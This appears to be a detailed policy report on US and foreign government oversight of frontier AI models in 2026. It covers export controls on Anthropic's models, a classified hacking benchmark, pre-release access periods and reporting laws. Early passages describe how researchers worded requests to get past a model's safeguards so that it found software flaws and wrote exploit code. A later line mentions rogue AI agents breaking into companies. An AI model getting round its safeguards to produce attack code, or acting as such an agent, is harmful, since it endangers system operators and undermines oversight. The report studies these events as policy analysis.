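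Amazon's researchers then found another way past the safeguards by wording a request so that Fable 5 identified software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon was a Glasswing partner, so it had reason to know the Mythos models well. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who took concerns about Anthropic's models to senior officials that week, according to a Reuters report in Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*. The administration also worried that China might gain access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

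The two sides give different accounts of what happened next. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks said the government then acted reluctantly, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. A source told Fortune (2026) that in a series of frantic calls, the company argued that the method was simple and that other models could do the same things, but officials insisted that the method unlocked dangerous abilities.

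At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that immediately required it to have a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

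The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American hospitals and software firms that were using Mythos 5 to repair their systems. Older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed available.

Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That fear was reasonable, given what Mythos 5 could do to Firefox. But Anthropic says he gave no details of the weakness that had prompted the order, which made it hard for the company to know what to fix.

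It is also unclear how thoroughly officials had checked Amazon's finding themselves. In a June 18 letter, members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to explain its technical evaluation (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told a House committee that the order had not been reviewed by other agencies and did not need to be (S&P Global, 2026). Commerce could have drawn on CAISI's testers without such a review.

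### The letter's legal grounds

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The Commerce Department sends such letters fairly regularly, for instance to makers of chips and chip-making equipment that sell to China. It does not publish the letters, and it often follows them with a broader public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the use of such a letter is not new, but describes this one's breadth as unprecedented.

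The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a controlled item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

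Both depend on treating the model as something the export rules cover. Those rules apply to physical goods, software and technology, and they define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Instructions for making a jet engine part clearly qualify, but it's harder to say what item Fable 5 is needed for, and according to Mayer Brown the letter does not specify one. The Biden administration issued an earlier rule in January 2025 that covered model weights but not models as such, and the Trump administration declined to enforce it.

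The treatment of remote access was an even bigger change. The letter treated the use of Fable 5 by, say, a programmer in Toronto as an export, even though the weights stay on a server in the United States and only the answers cross the border. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export, provided that they did not receive the technology or source code behind it. Cloud companies had relied on that advice for years, and it was still on the BIS website.

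Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that BIS did not already have that power. This is a fair inference, though legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency arguably already has.

The military intelligence ground fits the stated danger better, but it doesn't easily explain why the order covered so many people. The regulation concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, whereas the order applied equally to a Canadian nurse and a British engineer working in San Francisco, regardless of any suspected link to a foreign military.

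On the emerging technology ground, the members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the agency review and public notice process that the same section sets out for identifying such technologies. Kessler told the House committee that no agency review was required. But a review might have involved the NSA, which had been using Mythos Preview since April and could have judged how much Amazon's method added to an attacker's abilities.

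Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order and stop the government from enforcing it. The company argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its legal powers. The department withdrew the controls at the end of June, which gave the company the access it wanted but did not settle whether remote use of a model counts as an export.

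### The objections to the order

Anthropic obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding. It said that the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any trick. It argued that if such a narrow weakness justified recalling a model, no developer could release a new one. The company still supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

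After two weeks of work with officials and Amazon, Anthropic published its test results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it is believable because most of what Amazon had shown was the ability to find flaws, which publicly available models already did well.

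UK AISI's work gave officials more reason to worry than Amazon's did. In only a few days, its testers had got Fable 5 to take several steps of an attack in a row, and they thought they might get further. If the Commerce Department was worried about what a foreign intelligence service could do with months of effort, those results were better evidence. They were also available before the release, when asking for a delay would have disrupted far fewer people.

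Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order. Its organiser, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that the government had set a precedent against using American models for defensive research. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories wrote that AI had been finding flaws and producing working attacks "at superhuman levels since last year", so Fable 5 did not add much. That seems right for finding flaws, but less so for producing attacks, because Mythos 5 did about ten times as well as Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's own Firefox test. Fable 5, though, had safeguards meant to block such attacks.

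The experts also objected that Amazon's method was ordinary defensive work. As Anthropic describes it, the researchers essentially asked Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix any problems. A programmer protecting a hospital's records would ask the same thing. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's research, said that defenders would need this kind of help to keep up with attackers. Safeguards that stop a model from finding flaws will also stop it from fixing them, because it has to find a flaw first.

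A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" in how Anthropic approached the release, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An administration official said other companies' models were not yet good enough to be a national security threat, but that anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. The official wanted time to strengthen the government's defences first. Another person familiar with the matter called the result a "de-facto licensing regime".

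### How Anthropic got its models back

On June 26, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 without a licence to approved US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The exemption covered foreign employees of Anthropic and the approved organisations, but foreign partners still had to wait. Lutnick said in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that the company had committed to work with the government on protocols and standards. He also reserved the right to change the terms again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

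The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, although no law had required the company to seek approval before releasing it. Mythos 5 was again available to the approved US organisations, and Anthropic was still talking with the government about when its other partners could have access.

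Anthropic had trained an additional filter that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. The company said CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The new filter also interrupted ordinary programming work more often, which made the model somewhat less useful.

The settlement did little about foreign access, which was the subject of the original order. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the department's concern about foreign nationals. Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide with better safeguards but no announced nationality check. This suggests that officials used export controls mainly because they were the quickest way to make Anthropic deal with the jailbreak.

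DW reported that Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, which Reuters saw, mentioned Anthropic's agreement to proactively detect and address security risks. Anthropic published a longer list of commitments, which included giving designated officials expanded access, before release, to any model that "materially" advances the frontier in areas important to national security, and to its safeguards. Its technical staff would work with the government's testers, and it would provide computing power for their tests. It would also notify officials of significant jailbreaks and send them its misuse reports before publishing them.

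Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the seriousness of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposed four questions: how much more the method lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would score low for seriousness on the first question if Anthropic's tests are right, but it might score high on the last two, since a short request to fix some code takes little skill to write. In June, officials had no such scale, and they and the company had no agreed level at which the government should step in.

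Anthropic's choices largely determined what officials knew about Mythos Preview in April. The company gave the model to the NSA but only briefed CISA on it. Officials helped test Fable 5, but the government acted only when another company brought it a finding after the release. The June commitments should give government testers more time with the next such model. But they are promises by one company, and they do not specify who decides whether a model advances the frontier enough to qualify.

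## The June 2026 executive order on classified benchmarks and 30 days of access

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. CAISI was already testing unreleased models under its agreements with developers. The order added a role for the NSA, a classified test of hacking ability, and up to 30 days in which officials could use a model before the developer's outside partners got it.

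### The benchmark and the access period

Section 3 of Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies had to consult the Commerce Department, but its testing body, CAISI, got no leading role.

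The NSA's director makes the final decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but the wording leaves the scope of that decision unclear. The sentence that gives the director "such a determination" comes right after one about setting the threshold, so it could mean deciding where the threshold lies, which models reach it, or, as most commentators assume, both.

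Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to several security firms on September 1. The developer can first ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the developer can let officials use it from August 2. The public would get the model after the security firms, if at all.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offers officials two days is within the terms. The period ends when the model goes to "other trusted partners", which may be long before public release. Several news reports are wrong about this, including WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, which describes 30 days of exclusive access before a model's public release. Many companies had used Mythos Preview for weeks before Anthropic announced it. If the period had ended with the announcement, those companies could have had the model before the government did.

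The order doesn't explain how the NSA can judge a model it doesn't have yet. The access period applies to models that are already covered, so the developer would have to allow some testing beforehand or send in its own results. It is also unclear what happens after the access period. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the government's access could end, or the two sides could agree to extend it. They could also keep a model among trusted partners indefinitely, because the order sets no time limit on that stage.

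Developers and officials are to choose the trusted partners together, to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. The order gives no criteria for choosing them. Under another section, CISA is to help agencies, local governments and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get covered models where appropriate. This could prevent a repeat of April, when Anthropic chose its own partners and CISA had no access to Mythos Preview.

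The order also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. Companies and infrastructure operators can join voluntarily. If the clearinghouse works, officials who find a flaw during the access period will be able to report it there.

In return for access, the government has to protect the developer's secrets and guard against misuse by its own staff. A final clause rules out using the section to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

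### The May draft and its 90 days

Trump had planned to sign an almost identical order on May 21. He called off the signing when technology executives were already travelling to Washington for the ceremony, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). He told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

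Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* includes the full draft. Its section on frontier models matches the signed order almost word for word, except that officials could have had access to a model for up to 90 days. Participation was also voluntary under the draft, which had the same clause against licensing.

The night before the planned signing, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly told the president that companies were already cooperating and that reviews could slow them down and help China. Sacks also feared that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* cites press reports that companies had pushed for a period of just 14 days. Elon Musk and Meta denied stopping the order.

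There was a good case against a 90-day wait. Anthropic expected competitors to match Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, so waiting 90 days could have used up a quarter to half of its lead. Banks and software makers would also have gone without the model during that time. Developers are also more likely to take part if the period is shorter.

Thirty days may well be enough for skilled testers to learn a model's main capabilities, since UK AISI needed only hours to find a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. But it leaves little time for repairs, because getting thousands of hospitals and power companies to install patches takes much longer.

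The order came back partly because some of the largest AI companies wanted one. WIRED's sources say that executives warned officials that models were becoming more powerful and that the White House could not put off a decision forever. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the proposal, and Trump approved it on June 1. Some people involved had wanted a mandatory scheme, but according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks kept it voluntary and secured the 30-day limit.

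### What the order leaves out

The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen or a nerve agent, or plan a drone attack, would fall outside it unless the model was also good at breaking into computers. This focus makes sense as a response to Mythos, but it leaves officials dependent on CAISI's agreements to learn about other dangers early.

In September, Trump and six AI companies signed a separate accord that does cover biological and chemical threats. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It therefore deals mainly with how companies check their own models, and doesn't give the NSA anything to test.

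Participation in the June scheme is voluntary. The order sets no penalty for refusing and gives the government no power to stop a release if the test results are alarming. The access period also counts back from a planned release to partners, so it never starts for a model that a company keeps for internal use.

A developer can refuse to give the NSA access to a model, but it may not be able to stop the NSA from designating the model as covered. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, wrote that the NSA decides whether a model is covered "through a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). This worry applies mainly to models that the NSA can get some other way, for example as a customer. The NSA can't run its benchmark on a model if the developer keeps it to itself and declines to take part.

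### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 before the agencies had finished the benchmark. It had been showing the model to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology then asked the company to release the model first to a small group of partners. Axios said this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

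A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. OpenAI's own results partly support that comparison. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the strongest version was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, while using about a third as many output tokens. But in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete one on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks.

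About 20 companies got GPT-5.6 on June 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved their participation, but OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about their participation. These arrangements differ because approval would mean that officials could have turned a company down.

CAISI carried out further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had approved the model's release. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. OpenAI released the model broadly on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

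Section 3 of the executive order would have given officials a period with GPT-5.6 before the partners got it, but about 20 companies were using the model while CAISI was still testing it. The government did get almost two more weeks before the public launch.

### The unpublished August framework

A White House official told reporters that the agencies had finished the voluntary framework, which sets out how developers and officials are to work together, by its deadline at the start of August. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, notes that rogue AI agents had broken into real companies only weeks before. On August 4, White House staff went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. The staff did not plan to publish it, so what outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings.

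According to these sources, the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" is clearly defined. Read literally, "national security risk" could include biological weapons, which the order's benchmark does not cover. Several offices would take part in the reviews.

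Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives a better idea of what customers will get, including the safeguards. But it also means the government learns of new abilities later, perhaps after the developer has used the model internally for weeks.

During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed records of who used it, and employees would have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes these employees to include the developer's own staff. If so, taking part could be expensive, since a company might have to stop using its best model for up to a month. The restrictions would also reduce the risk of theft or misuse while officials work on repairs.

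The framework excludes open-weight models and explicitly does not restrict them after release. This is a serious gap because early warning is most useful for models that nobody can recall. Many of the models that most worry US officials come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which would be unlikely to give them to the NSA anyway, but American developers of open models could have taken part. Cairncross called for the worldwide adoption of American open-source AI the same day companies learned of the exclusion, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

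Smaller companies worry about the exclusion for a different reason. They told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Some developers of open models did not know whether they could submit their models.

How much the government has used the framework is unclear. On August 27, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all the models" but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The White House's September request to hold new models back from UK AISI suggests that US officials expected to test them first.

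The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News reported on it, and on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown. Outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Whether developers can really refuse

The administration's case rests on the text of the order and on the freedom companies keep, since no rule requires a developer to submit a model, wait for a result or follow advice. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the scheme as an "early look" at powerful models that makes officials more aware of security risks without compulsory licensing. On this view, OpenAI accepted a short delay because it wanted to cooperate.

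The Center for American Progress argues that the government now sets the standards for new models and decides who gets them early and when the public can have them. It says these steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. Adam Conner, who wrote both this analysis and the October article, worries most about favouritism. He writes that under secret rules a president could make one political party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, or hold back one company's model while a competitor's goes ahead.

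These abuses are hypothetical, and Conner offers no evidence that officials have committed either. He accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and thinks presidents may need the power to restrict a model temporarily. He wants Congress to define that power, with public disclosure and review by the courts.

Some critics on the right agree about the licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects the result to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than President Biden's AI policy. Biden's 2023 order included some mandatory requirements, but companies could read them, whereas the 2026 order's benchmarks are classified.

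Trump cited no particular statute in the order. Just Security's article, written before the letter to Anthropic, argues that he could not lawfully have imposed licensing without one, and that the courts would quickly stop any agency that tried. This is persuasive about the order. But ten days later the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models off the market under export control law, which has real penalties.

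Refusing a request is therefore risky even though the order is voluntary. A developer that refused might eventually persuade a court that export controls don't apply to its model, but it could lose weeks of sales first. Nobody outside the talks knows how much this risk influenced OpenAI. Altman was already showing officials the model before the action against Anthropic, so he would probably have cooperated to some extent anyway.

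According to Axios' source, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure before the launch that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that no approval exists. But the delay lasted less than two weeks, and one case is not enough to show that the government can routinely hold back a model against its developer's wishes.

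The companies' statements are mixed. Anthropic called the order "an important step" and offered to help carry it out. Writing about the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI said it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default, because the process kept good tools from users and defenders. Altman called the limited launch "bad news". But according to Just Security, OpenAI had also told Politico that it would push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems. OpenAI seems to object less to government testing than to negotiating each release separately.

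Just Security's article also suggests that large developers may benefit from the arrangement. They help design the rules and choose the trusted partners, while smaller competitors have to guess what officials want. This may partly explain why the companies protested so little, although a developer worried about hackers could also support the order sincerely.

### Outside assessors and the case for secrecy

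Some critics accept that the government should test models but object to giving the NSA so much of the work. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. A badly chosen test could miss a dangerous model or cause trouble for a harmless one.

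Liu proposes having federally funded research and development centres act as outside assessors of the government's evaluation standards. These centres work mainly for government agencies but are not part of them. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and centres run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure buildings and experience in AI and hacking, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. Liu admits that this would take more time and money.

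The centres would be more independent of the companies than of the government. Liu wants the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, to appoint them, so they might hesitate to tell the NSA, an important customer, that its test is poor. They could still find technical errors that the NSA's staff had missed.

Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A water company could then see whether it qualified and complain if officials left it out. Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored a bill to put the oversight of frontier AI under civilian control, and argues that all of this work belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". But a civilian agency would have trouble matching the NSA's knowledge of how foreign intelligence services break into computers.

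The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that detailed hacking tests could help criminals judge and improve their own systems. Secrecy also helps keep the tasks out of training data. If the tasks draw on flaws that only the NSA knows about, publishing them would reveal those flaws.

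These reasons are weaker for the threshold and don't really apply to the procedure. A developer that doesn't know the threshold can't tell in advance whether its next model will be covered, which makes a launch harder to plan. The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not see its own result. The order never required the framework to be classified. A White House official defended keeping it private in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), saying that unclassified material is not necessarily something "we are going to broadcast to everyone". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger AI rules, replied that a rulebook known only to technology companies "doesn't work".

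The government has shown that it can publish a conclusion without the dangerous details. On December 2, Cairncross's office, the NSA and CISA announced that American AI companies had recently told them of discoveries that weaken some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies had studied the discoveries with the companies and saw no immediate, widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. They did not name the affected systems but urged companies to upgrade faster, before criminals and foreign governments have the same abilities. It is unclear whether the companies reported the discoveries through the August framework or contacted the agencies directly.

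## Laws that require developers to report to governments

No US federal law required the companies to tell officials about those cryptographic discoveries. From October 2023 to January 2025, the government had a reporting rule for frontier models that covered information including test results. Under the reporting laws that have since taken effect in Europe and the United States, officials get most of their information about a model's abilities when it is released or after something has gone wrong.

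### The US reporting rule of 2023 to 2025

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on October 30, told the Commerce Department to collect information from any company that was developing or intended to develop a "dual-use foundation model". Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, and how they protected both from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. Until the government issued guidance for these tests, companies had to submit whatever results they had on a few subjects, including biological weapons and the ability to find and exploit software flaws.

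Officials had to decide which models the reporting rules covered before anybody had tested them, so Biden's 2023 executive order set a provisional compute threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and total computing power, regardless of their use. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) noted that most AI systems would probably be exempt from the testing and reporting requirements.

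Congress had passed no law on the subject, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. The act is best known for letting the government give its own orders priority with manufacturers, but it also lets officials question companies about whether industry can meet the needs of national defence. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office, has long used this power to survey military suppliers. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. A frontier developer could easily afford the fine, but the risk of prison might deter its executives from refusing.

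The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued that Biden had exceeded the law, which earlier presidents had used for shortages and production crises. This objection seems weaker against a questionnaire than against an order that tells companies what they may build, since Congress wrote the survey power to gather information. But a permanent duty to report test results goes well beyond an occasional survey, and no court ever ruled on it.

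On September 11, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a regular reporting schedule in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The proposal kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for models. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the cluster rule would apply to machines joined by very fast connections and capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. Each quarter, companies past either threshold would tell BIS what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the companies would have 30 days to answer.

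The answers would have covered the company's development work, cybersecurity and red-team results (Baker Botts, *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements*). Companies with nothing to report might also have had to confirm that (AGORA, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). The duty would have applied only to "covered U.S. persons" (Steptoe, *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*). A Chinese company training a model in China would therefore not have had to report to BIS.

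President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. BIS never finalized its proposal, so the quarterly reports never started. The Biden White House had said in January 2024 that the Commerce Department was already using the Defense Production Act to make leading developers report, and BIS ran a pilot survey that year, but the government did not publish the answers. They may have contained little about dangerous abilities. By public estimates, no model released before the order ended had reached 10^26 operations, so officials would have received mostly plans.

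### The European Union and China

The EU AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that the model will reach it. The notice must show that the model meets the threshold, so it mainly covers computing power. The developer can also argue in it that the model is harmless despite its size.

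This duty began on August 2, 2025, and the Act let the Commission start enforcing it a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duty began.

Officials learn much more from the model report in the EU's code of practice. The Commission published the code in July 2025 as one way to comply with the Act. A developer that signs it promises to send the Commission's AI Office a report by the time it puts a model on the EU market. The report describes the model's abilities, the developer's tests for risks such as cyberattacks and help with weapons, and the developer's reasons for releasing the model. A developer that needs more time can send an interim version and finish the report within 15 business days.

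OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and find another way to show that it does. The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and, in serious cases, restrict the model or remove it from the EU market. The Office has less power over a model that is never sold in Europe. An American company that uses a model only for its own research, or shares it with a few American partners, might have no obligations to the Commission for months.

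Under rules in force since August 2023, a company in China must file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. This covers nearly any general chatbot. The company submits a safety assessment, the questions it used to test the model, and information about its training data. Officials also try the model before they allow the service to open, and they can order an unregistered service to shut down.

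By law, Chinese officials thus get to test a model before its public launch, which neither the US government nor the Commission routinely does. But the official standard for these tests lists 31 risks, nearly all in the content a model produces, such as political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computers. The rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so officials don't learn from the filing about abilities the company is using internally.

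### California and New York

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), state legislators turned from making developers liable for harm to making them disclose more, partly because of the controversy over that bill. Newsom signed the new, less strict version, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

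SB 53 covers developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, or have begun training one and intend to use that many. The heaviest duties apply to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they deal with catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When they release a model, they must also publish a report with a summary of their risk assessments. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging on frameworks like these. But the frameworks describe a company's procedures, so an official can't tell from them what a particular model can do.

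Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Among the laws in force, this one comes closest to requiring regular reports on unreleased models. But the summary gives the developer's own judgment of the risk and doesn't have to include test results. The office that receives it mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. It may pass incident reports to the federal government, but the law sets up no regular channel to the NSA or CISA.

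Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in immediate danger. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that under the state laws, some of these incidents count only if they cause actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights, SB 53 requires a developer in California to report the theft only if it leads to death or injury, though defence officials would want to know the same day.

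Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. After amendments in 2026, it closely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Reports go to a new office in the state's financial regulator. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law.

The table puts these duties in the order in which they apply to a model.

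| Stage | Rule | Who reports | What they send, and to whom | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and training | US rule (ended January 2025) | Developers above 10^26 operations; owners of clusters above 10^20 a second | Plans, security measures and test results, to BIS | Quarterly, as proposed in 2024 | $10,000 or a year in prison |
| Training | EU AI Act | Developers above 10^25 operations | Evidence that the model meets the threshold, to the European Commission | Two weeks after reaching it, or knowing that the model will | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
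| Internal use | California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Summary of catastrophic risks, to the Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on the developer's schedule | $1 million per violation |
| Before public launch | China's generative AI rules | Companies with public services that could influence opinion | Safety assessment, data sources and test questions, to the internet regulator | Before the service opens | Suspension of the service |
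| Release | EU code of practice | Signatories with models above 10^25 operations | Report on abilities, tests and safeguards, to the AI Office | By the EU launch | Same as the EU AI Act |
| Release | California SB 53; New York RAISE Act from 2027 | Large developers above 10^26 operations | Report on the model and its risks, to the public | By the release | $1 million; in New York, $3 million for repeat violations |
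| After an incident | EU code; SB 53; RAISE Act | Developers covered by each | Account of the incident, to the AI Office or the state | 2 to 15 days in the EU, 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | As above |

### When the notices would arrive

Suppose an American company starts training a model on March 1, 2027, with 100,000 chips. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second but averages only 40% of that because it spends much of its time waiting for data. The cluster does 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^24 a day. It passes 10^25 operations in about 3 days and 10^26 in about 29. Training ends after 100 days and about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. Staff begin to use the model internally on June 21, and the company releases it in the United States and Europe on September 1.

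- **January 15.** If the 2024 US proposal had become law, BIS would have received a quarterly report that mentioned the planned run, about six weeks before it began. The company would also have had to report the cluster, whose peak speed of 10^20 operations a second just meets the proposed threshold. BIS could have asked about security, but there was no model to test.
- **March 17.** This is the latest date for the EU notice if the company counts from the day it passed 10^25 operations, March 3. It had planned a much bigger run, so it probably knew that it would pass the threshold and owed the notice before training began. On March 3 the model had received about 3% of its eventual training.
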